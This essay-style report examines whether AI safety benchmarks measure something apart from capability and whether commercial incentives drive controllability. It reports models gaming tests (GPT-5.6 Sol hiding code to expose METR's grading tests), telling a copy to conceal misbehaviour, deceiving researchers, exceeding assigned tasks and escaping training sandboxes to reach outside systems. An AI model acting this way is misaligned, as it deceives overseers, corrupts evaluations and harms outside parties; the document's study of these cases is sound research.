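In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), safety training changed four small chat models' scores by less than four points in either direction on each of four general tests. Newer results like these don't support the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which describes the safety tax as a loss that fine-tuning for safety will "inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* sensibly recommends measuring the loss each time instead of assuming it.

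### Alignment during pre-training

All of these methods change a model after pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pre-training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents showing AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown.

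The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate only to 31%. The documents also helped on scenarios they hadn't covered, where misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%. After both models received the same post-training and a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were still 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the other.

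This improvement doesn't come from refusals, since the models had to pick one of the two actions. It doesn't come from greater ability either, since the average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, or to 47% when the researchers added the documents only towards the end of pre-training. When they added the documents throughout, scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74%, while instruction-following didn't change. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat their training runs, so some of this may be chance.

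Alignment pretraining changed the models' inclinations, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions. Those answers show what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, but an agent with real tools might act differently. If the effect does carry over to agents, customers would have trouble noticing this kind of alignment, because most of them would never see the behaviour it prevents. InstructGPT's training made a product that people plainly preferred, but a company that adopted alignment pretraining might be accepting slightly lower scores to prevent that behaviour.

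## Whether tests can measure safety apart from capability

When customers can't see an improvement in alignment, somebody else has to measure it. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. But a more capable model may do better on a safety benchmark because it is better at answering questions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. It examines dozens of models to see which safety benchmarks make this easy.

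### One number for capability

To get a single measure of capability, Ren and colleagues first collected scores on 12 well-known benchmarks, covering areas such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They tested 27 base models and 26 chat models, most of them the same systems before and after post-training. All the models were publicly downloadable and date from 2024 or earlier.

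They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that benchmarks with more varied scores wouldn't count for more. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models out most. This sum is called the first principal component, and its value for each model is that model's capability score. An average model scores zero. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

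The capability score is a single number, but it captured most of the differences between models' results on the 12 benchmarks. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models.

The last step was to see whether models that rank high on capability also rank high on a given safety benchmark. Spearman's rank correlation measures this from the order of the models alone:

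ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models finish in the same order on both tests, except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give roughly 0. Ren and colleagues write correlations as percentages, so 0.9 becomes 90%. This means the two rankings agree closely, not that capability accounts for 90% of safety.

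Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they report that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models.

### Tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour

The table gives some of the correlations between safety benchmarks and the capability score. A positive number means that more capable models did better on safety, and a negative number means they did worse.

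| Benchmark | What a high score means | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral cases correctly | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the truth over a common misconception | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that another model rates highly | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −79.2% | −31.4% |
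| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −48.3% | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's own opinion | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −90.6% | −88.6% |

Scores on the first three benchmarks correlate with capability about as strongly as scores on the capability benchmarks correlate with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better results on all three and call this progress on safety. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem.

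ETHICS mostly tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the flattery test measure what it tends to do. A human sociopath could presumably do well on ETHICS and badly on the other two. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring, because they found that plausible arguments poorly predicted the correlations with capability.

The negative correlations also need careful interpretation. MACHIAVELLI scores varied little between models, and a rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so −49.9% could reflect a consistent but trivial decline. WMDP treats hazardous knowledge as unsafe, so knowledgeable models are almost bound to do badly on it.

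The critics' argument depends more directly on instruction-following. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and its scores have a 57.8% correlation with capability among chat models. RuLES tests whether models keep to a rule throughout a conversation. Its correlation with capability is 41.6% on the basic tests, 23.5% when users make unrelated requests, and 16.1% when they try to talk the model out of the rule. Ordinary obedience thus seems to improve with capability, but resistance to users who work against a rule seems to track capability much less closely.

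### Two scores for calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Calibration is useful for safety because people need to know when to distrust an answer. Whether it improves with capability depends almost entirely on which of two standard formulas one uses to measure it.

One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. If a model is right with probability p and always claims confidence c, the simplest version of the score is:

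Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

A lower score is better, but only the first term measures calibration. The second term shrinks as a model gets more answers right, provided it is right more than half the time. Three hypothetical models illustrate the effect.

| Model | Right | Claims to be sure | Calibration term | Other term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
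| B | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 90% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Model C gets a better Brier score than model A because it answers more questions correctly, even though A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly and C's is off by 20 percentage points.

The alternative, root-mean-square calibration error, uses only the first term. For this comparison, Ren and colleagues correlated each score with the models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, instead of with the capability score. They reversed both scores so that higher meant better calibrated. Among chat models, the correlation was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error. Among image-recognition models, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%.

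The Brier correlations are unsurprising, because accuracy is part of the formula. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score is reasonable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes. Using it to compare different models is misleading.

Their low figure for calibration error is less reliable than it looks. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the same correlation was 47.9%, above their threshold for "low". It fell to −7.0% after they adjusted the models' confidence with a standard correction. With only 26 models, chance alone can easily move a correlation near zero by 20 points, so it's hard to conclude much more than that calibration error follows accuracy far less closely than the Brier score does.

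### Why scores rise together

A high correlation between safety and capability scores across models could have several causes. Answering the safety questions might require the same abilities as answering the capability questions. Companies that can afford larger models might also spend more on safety training. Or both scores might have improved over the years for separate reasons.

Base models have had no post-training, so differences in safety training can't explain why their ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of about 70% with capability. The cause must lie in pre-training, and the obvious candidate explanation is that models learning more from text also learn more about ethics and common misconceptions.

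Results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, suggest something different. More capable models tended to resist jailbreaks less, but the correlation between capability and resistance was much stronger among base models (−79.2%) than among chat models (−31.4%). This is probably because a capable model with no training in refusal answers a harmful request competently, whereas a post-trained model's response depends on what its developer taught it. If so, these correlations partly reflect how companies trained their models in a particular period, and they could change when the training does. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring them again as new methods come into use.

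A test's format and scoring can also affect its correlation with capability, even when the questions stay the same. The 81.2% correlation for TruthfulQA came from a multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers and another model judged whether they were true, the correlation was 32.8%. It rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative, a requirement that excludes true but useless answers such as "I have no comment."

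Researchers may still be able to improve safety separately when it is highly correlated with capability. Children's height and vocabulary are closely correlated across a primary school, but a child can learn new words without growing. Similarly, the ThinkSafe training described earlier greatly reduced harmful answers while leaving reasoning scores almost unchanged in most models. To learn what a method does, researchers have to test a model's safety and capability before and after applying it. Kapelko's measure of leakage relies on correlations instead of these before-and-after tests.

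A low correlation with capability proves even less, because a benchmark that scored models at random would also have one. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation is no evidence of a good benchmark, and none of their results shows that a higher score on any of these tests would make a catastrophe less likely. Most of the scores are also averages, which can hide rare failures.

Ren and colleagues want to define AI safety research as work on goals that are empirically separable from general capability. This definition suits a donor deciding what to fund, because a property that improves whenever models improve probably needs less help. Someone predicting how safe future models will be should still count that property.

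### Results on newer models

Ren and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis because some of their tests need probabilities that the companies don't release. In a separate check, GPT-4o scored well above every open model they had, so their correlations didn't cover the best systems even in 2024.

A single number still summarises most capability benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in a newer set of benchmarks, including tests of economically useful work. It also points out that either a single underlying capability or several that improved together over time would produce this result. A capability score is a convenient summary either way, but it isn't evidence that models have one general ability.

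*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on safety. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash, on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked them reliably. The models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to their rankings on capability tests than to one another. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models did worse. The findings held when Desai and colleagues analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

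They looked most closely at BBQ, a test of social bias that is often the only one companies report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a strong correlation with capability (76.8%) only for BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. On ambiguous questions like the one about the gym, the more capable chat models they tested did somewhat worse.

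The newer results don't reduce safety to capability, however. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues found that a single underlying trait was especially bad at predicting both kinds of refusal. They also found that the scoring method could matter more than the subject, since benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did.

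Agents are a harder test because they can do harm as well as describe it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results for up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and must identify the unsafe ones. Accuracy on R-Judge, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, correlated with MMLU scores at 71%. In the same answers, the share of safe records that a model correctly identified as safe correlated with MMLU scores at only 16%.

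A program that called every record unsafe would get an official R-Judge score of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though those five made some distinction between safe and unsafe records.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and scores them as safer when they complete less of the work. A model can therefore look safe because it tried a task and failed. The model with the best AgentHarm score, Llama-3.1-8B, was also among the weakest on a test of advanced science, but the AgentHarm score alone doesn't show whether incompetence was the reason it scored so well.

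Wang and colleagues also show that correlations based on a small number of models can easily be misleading. Across seven models, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −64% with the ability to recognise safe records on R-Judge, but across 18 models the correlation was 2%. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −44% across 21 models and −16% across 40, although this change could be due to chance.

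Comparing models from the same organisation is a better test of the critics' claim, because it removes some of the differences in how models are trained. In the six organisations with at least four models each, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −14% in the blackmail scenarios and 26% on a jailbreak test. Models from different organisations also differed in safety when their capability scores were similar. The samples are small, and a test of static knowledge may miss the skills that agents need. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that this kind of safety comes automatically with capability, and what each organisation does seems to matter a good deal.

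### Scoring a model that cheats

Capability tests can have the reverse problem, since scoring one may require an evaluator to decide whether the model behaved acceptably. METR (2026) ran into this in June when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not the time the model spends running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

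METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

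The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. But METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so a forecaster counting progress in doublings would be uncertain by more than four doublings.

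None of these ways of scoring a cheating attempt measures capability in the sense used here, which is what the model can achieve when it is trying. Counting the attempt as a failure hides any ability the model had to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming skill it may lack. Excluding such attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

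The lowest figure is the most useful to a customer, who wants to know how much work the model will finish within the rules. That figure is closer to effectiveness than to capability, as defined earlier. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities can't dismiss the cheating, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer system is itself a dangerous skill. But 270 hours would be a poor estimate of that danger, since the number depends on which flaws happened to exist in METR's tests.

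Better tests could narrow the range. Evaluators could repair the flaws and run the same tasks again, or vary the instructions to see how often the model cheats when the prohibition is clearer. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect the rate. For the time being, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.)

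METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would probably also notice more worrying behaviour, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more concerned if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to hide them. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about being evaluated by METR, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A lower rate of cheating next time could therefore mean better alignment or a greater ability to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't determine which, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

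## Why companies pay for controllability

If tests can't yet tell outsiders how safe a model is, a forecaster can still ask what its developer stands to gain by making it safe. The critics think the developer gains a lot. Their commercial argument has four premises:

1. Customers pay for the results they intended.
2. A poorly controlled system often fails to produce those results.
3. Buyers can see the failure and trace it to the system.
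4. The company that made the system bears the cost.

If all these premises are true, a company that cares only about profit will still spend money on controllability until further improvement costs more than it earns. How much it spends depends on how far each premise holds, which varies widely between products.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, while more and more human work consists of controlling it. They think market forces will drive most of this change, with some help from regulation.

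### A robot that cleans the house

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that a company trains by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot might throw away the ornaments because they gather dust, and a more capable robot would clear the shelves faster. Hardly anyone would buy such a robot. Better motors and planning won't lead to sales until the company improves its control of the robot by finding a way to teach it what people mean by a clean house.

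Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example, a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so an over-literal system would fail long before it could do much damage.

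These examples are convincing because the failures are frequent and obvious. Nobody would buy a robot that ruins something in every house, but one that ruins something in one house in ten thousand might sell very well, and the company would have much less reason to fix it. A robot that hides the ornaments it breaks might even get better reviews than one that leaves them on the floor. Good behavior on small jobs is reassuring about large jobs only if the two are similar.

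Customers also don't want every kind of control. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* calls much alignment work "product development in disguise" and compares RLHF to marketing focus groups. It argues that a company selling a general-purpose model wants to suit as many buyers as possible, so it has an incentive to limit the model's behaviour as little as it can. OpenAI, for instance, planned to give ChatGPT a minimal set of guidelines that customers could adapt. According to the essay, online platforms had already taken a similar approach, moderating content only as much as their revenue required.

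The essay is hostile to the companies, but it agrees with the commercial argument that they pay to make models obedient because obedience helps sell them. It disagrees about how much this protects the public.

### Products that companies had to withdraw

Another version of the argument concerns products that companies have to take offline. Belfield (2023) wrote *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* just after GPT-4's release, while working at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. ChatGPT had by then passed 100 million users, and OpenAI had never had to take it down.

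Companies have withdrawn or restricted chatbots and language models that behaved badly in public. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after 16 hours because it had made racist remarks. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that presented invented academic papers as real, after three days. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and later made threats, and Microsoft then limited the number of messages in a conversation.

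Companies have reason to prevent failures that lead them to withdraw a product, because a withdrawn product earns nothing. But Tay and Galactica had no paying customers, so concern for the company's reputation explains their withdrawal better than lost sales do, and that concern applies only to failures that look bad in public. A list of withdrawn products also leaves out any unsafe ones that stayed on the market. Belfield considers safety the key to ChatGPT's success but also mentions its interface and word of mouth, and nobody can tell from one product how much each contributed.

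One of Belfield's examples supports the opposite conclusion. In February 2023, Meta released the full weights of its language model LLaMA, which soon appeared on the forum 4chan. Belfield expected people there to use it to mass-produce disinformation and hate. The victims would have no connection to Meta, and Meta couldn't take back copies already downloaded.

### Self-driving cars and social media

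Narayanan and Kapoor compare an industry in which safety was good for business with one in which it apparently wasn't. The first is self-driving cars, where they describe four companies as of early 2025. Waymo had a reputation for cautious deployment and openness, and the best safety results. Cruise had deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse results and was about to shut down. Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit, which had been notoriously lax. Tesla, which critics often accused of using its customers to test its software, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, whose effect on the company wasn't yet clear.

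They believe that safety helped cause commercial success here, and they give a plausible mechanism. Regulators revoked Cruise's licence, which was a large part of why it fell behind Waymo. Passengers may also have preferred safer cars, but the comparison doesn't show that this preference would have driven Cruise out of business without regulators' intervention. Four companies is also a very small sample, and better technology could have made Waymo both safer and more successful.

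Social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees. People have blamed these recommendation algorithms for many social ills, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the companies have arguably emphasized safety too little. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations.

One reason for the difference is that people can usually trace a car crash to a particular car. Showing that a social media feed caused a teenager's depression or a country's political divisions is extremely hard, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. The other reason is that society has had more than a century to develop standards for transport. In the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

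A crash also ruins the journey the passenger paid for, whereas a user who spends three hours on a feed may be getting what she chose at every moment. Better control over the algorithm could even make the feed more absorbing. The table applies the premises to four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Does it spoil what the customer wanted? | Can people see it and trace it? | Does the company pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
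| A coding agent deletes its user's files | Yes | Yes, almost at once | Partly, in lost trade and reputation |
| A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | Mostly, if regulators and courts act |
| A feed slowly harms its users | Often not | Rarely | Very little |
| A chatbot helps a criminal defraud someone | No | Sometimes, after an investigation | Little, unless the law makes it pay |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that the incentives in one use of AI will exist in another, even if both run on the same model.

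### When markets reward safety

The economics of product safety makes these conditions more precise. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, starts from an ideal case in which companies know how safe their products are, buyers can find out too, and buyers prefer safer products. In that case, buyers refuse dangerous products or pay less for them. A company that sells one also risks its reputation, lawsuits and burdensome regulation, which should worry any company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

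People who buy AI don't know enough to judge how safe it is. An airline passenger can't judge the safety of the software that flies the plane, and neural networks are even harder to explain than ordinary software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a bad way for buyers to learn when the failures can't be undone.

The company may not know how safe its product is either. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the tool seemed accurate in internal tests because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Epic missed the flaw in its tests even though it had strong commercial reasons to want an accurate tool.

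Even perfect information wouldn't deal with harm to people other than the buyer. Askell and colleagues use the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer. A car buyer has a strong interest in working brakes, but a buyer of facial recognition might be the one who misuses it, and preventing misuse might cost the seller more than the seller gains. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition that would require companies to invest in reducing such risks.

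Askell and colleagues also note that a company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes if its losses can't exceed what it is able to pay. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, and courts then took the whole company at that valuation, they would collect roughly $1,500 for each death.

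The owners would still have a strong reason to avoid losing everything, but no additional financial reason to avoid a disaster a hundred times worse than the one that bankrupts them. A global catastrophe would also affect the company's customers and staff, so the harm is never entirely external to the company. Askell and colleagues accept this, but think companies could still give such a catastrophe too little weight.

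Competition can weaken the incentive further. If the first company to build a system gets most of the reward, each month of testing increases the risk of losing it, and a company that cuts its testing puts pressure on the others to do the same. The strength of this pressure depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Drug companies also compete to be first without abandoning safety, most likely because law, regulation and the market already make their failures expensive.

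The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a study that finds a similar problem with catastrophes. Causing one hurts a company's business, but so does a catastrophe caused by a competitor. Companies may prefer a slower race but find it hard to slow down alone.

The more dangerous a company's competitors are, the more the shared danger weakens its incentive to make its own systems safe. Suppose a company and its only rival each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 19%, and by making its own systems perfectly safe the company lowers this by nine points to 10%, almost as much as the ten-point reduction it would get if it had no rival. If the rival's chance is 50%, the same precautions lower the total by only five points. Caution still reduces the total risk when a rival is dangerous, but the company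 gets a smaller reduction for the same money, and it may also fall behind its competitors.

### How much control a company will buy

A simple model shows how these incentives change as AI becomes more capable. A system attempts the task its customer intended with probability a, and completes whatever it attempts with probability c. If it completes the intended task, the company earns v. If it completes some other task, the company loses h and everyone else loses H. For simplicity, a failed attempt causes no loss, and completing the intended task is also worth v to society.

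Company's return per task = c × [av − (1 − a)h]

Society's return per task = c × [av − (1 − a)(h + H)]

Raising a turns some misdirected completions into intended ones, so the company gains c(v + h) for each unit of a, and society gains c(v + h + H). With invented values of c = 0.9, v = 100, h = 50 and H = 1,000, raising a by one percentage point is worth 1.35 to the company and 10.35 to society. The table shows three variations.

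| Case | Company's gain | Society's gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values (c = 0.9) | 1.35 | 10.35 | 9.00 |
| Less capable system (c = 0.45) | 0.68 | 5.18 | 4.50 |
| Buyers notice only one misdirected completion in five | 0.27 | 9.99 | 9.72 |
| Company has to pay a tenth of the external harm | 2.25 | 10.35 | 8.10 |

The first two rows support both sides of the dispute. When capability doubles, the company's incentive to improve control also doubles, as the critics would expect. But the shortfall doubles too, because a more capable system completes more of the wrong tasks. The company receives about 13% of the total benefit in both rows.

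In the third row, the company collects v from any customer who doesn't notice the failure, and avoids paying h. Its incentive falls by four-fifths, although the harm to outsiders is unchanged. In the fourth row, modest liability would raise the company's incentive by two-thirds but still leave most of the shortfall.

How well controlled the product will be also depends on the cost of control. Suppose each halving of the rate of misdirected attempts costs one unit per task. With c = 0.9, the company would stop when about 1.07% of attempts were misdirected, but society would want it to continue until about 0.14% were. With c = 0.45, the company would stop at 2.14%.

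The expected external harm is about 9.6 per task at both levels of capability, because the more capable system completes twice as many of the tasks it attempts, but the company has made misdirected attempts half as common. This result favors the critics, since commercial incentives keep the harm per task from rising even though the company ignores the victims.

However, this result holds only if the last failures are no harder to remove than the early ones, which seems doubtful for rare or well-hidden failures. It also assumes that H stays the same as systems improve, but an agent that can break into other companies' computers can do much more damage than one that can only write bad code. If H rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the expected external harm would rise from 9.6 to about 96 per task, but the company would spend the same amount on control because its calculation doesn't include H.

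The model also excludes misuse, where the intended task is itself the harmful one and raising a would increase the harm.

### Public alarm before the product goes on sale

In 2023, one AI researcher made a bolder commercial argument, based less on what customers wanted than on how the rest of society would react. He predicted that as AI became more powerful, governments, journalists, employees and company boards would become alarmed enough to stop the release of systems that nobody could show were safe. He compared this to American society's response to covid, which it largely ignored in February 2020 before locking down a few weeks later. A company's ability to align its systems could therefore become the main limit on what it could sell. Even someone who cared only about winning the AI race should invest in alignment and want a solution clear enough to convince nearly everyone.

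In the model, public alarm makes the company bear part of H before anyone is harmed. This works even if the company could never afford to compensate the victims of a disaster, because it can still lose a product launch. Public alarm is probably the best reason to think commercial pressure could cover dangers that customers don't notice.

But the researcher thought companies were not on track to solve the problem for systems more capable than humans, and he urged them to spend more. He also expected the public response to be badly managed. Regulators might concentrate on the wrong dangers or accept misleading evidence that a system is safe. A ban on releasing a system also doesn't stop a company from training it or using it internally, which can be dangerous too.

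If alignment methods become a major competitive advantage, companies may keep them secret. Commercial incentives would then lead to better methods, but other companies couldn't use them, including those whose systems most needed them.

### What companies did in 2026

Some decisions OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 let us compare these explanations. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits the customer explanation best. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

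OpenAI's explanation, quoted by Bloomberg, was that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about its work. Those are serious defects in a product meant to work unsupervised. A business that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to stay out of everything else and report honestly afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard for these customers.

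In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company said the new model followed users' directions more closely when producing documents and spreadsheets. It also claimed that the model outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was therefore advertising better control alongside greater capability, much as Garfinkel's example would suggest.

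Customers may not be the only reason OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1. OpenAI was already under scrutiny for its security incidents, and another one involving a new product could have brought more trouble from regulators or the courts. Its staff may also have thought it wrong to release the model. But a company with purely commercial motives could easily have made the same choice, and the delay was fairly short. GPT-6.2 came out two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have, depending on which day in October was planned.

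OpenAI's training pauses are harder to explain by sales, because nobody buys a model that is still in training. In August, the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, it stopped training its most capable models when an agent that should have had no internet access reached an outside chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1.

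Customers might still have mattered indirectly. An agent that gets answers from another chatbot during training may earn rewards for work it didn't do, which would presumably make it a worse product. Some buyers might also hesitate to trust a company that can't contain its own experiments.

Liability and regulation seem at least as important, though, because the people at risk were outsiders. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune. Any of them could complain to a regulator or consider a lawsuit. Such harm becomes expensive for a company when the victims are identifiable and know whom to blame, while harm spread thinly over millions of people would put much less pressure on it.

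According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI said that training frontier models without internet access is "the responsible approach" for now. That may be sincere. Askell and colleagues assume companies are interested only in profit because this gives a worst case, but they don't think it's true, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Still, a public statement of principle is weak evidence of motive, because a company worried about lawsuits would probably say the same thing.

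All four motives could justify a pause as short as 11 days, so the pause can't show which of them mattered. The restriction that followed may eventually be more informative. OpenAI says it will keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it has adequate safeguards. Customers want agents that can use the web, so training them offline could make them less useful. If OpenAI kept the restriction while a competitor won customers with agents trained online, current sales would be an unlikely reason. If it lifted the restriction early under that pressure, that would suggest that conviction and fear of regulators had been weaker than they seemed.

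The pause also did some good outside the company. OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments, and the agents found mistakes in OpenAI's own systems and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI reported the software flaws to the maintainers. Other users of that software will be safer without having paid for the work, so spending for private reasons can also have external benefits.

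In February, by contrast, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. News reports at the time said the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Competition is the obvious explanation, since the condition refers to competitors. Customers had little reason to defend the promise, because it mainly protected other people and keeping it could have made them wait longer for better models or buy them elsewhere. Liability and regulation evidently didn't give Anthropic enough reason to keep the promise either.

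Conviction is harder to rule out as a motive, because it could have led to either choice. People who sincerely feared a catastrophe might keep the promise whatever the consequences, or they might decide that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. The rewritten policy is consistent with the second view, but also with an ordinary wish not to lose business.

The loss of the promise looks more harmful in light of a study described by the University of Chicago. The study finds that when one company can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A promise that a company can withdraw when competition becomes intense is a weak commitment, and rivals who expected the withdrawal would have had little reason to slow down in response. By November, Bloomberg was reporting that both OpenAI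 and Anthropic had said it would make sense to pace development. Anthropic was then days away from selling shares to the public, and OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year.

This case is consistent with the commercial argument, which does not imply that a company would stop work to protect outsiders while its rivals continued. But a forecaster who treated Anthropic's promise as a fixed limit in January 2026 would have had to drop that assumption before the end of February.

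## Whether the controllability that sells also prevents catastrophe

Companies have commercial reasons to fix the failures their customers notice. Anyone who concludes that this also lowers the risk of catastrophe must assume that control good enough for customers will remain good enough when failures are rare, when the system hides them, or when the system is far more capable than today's.

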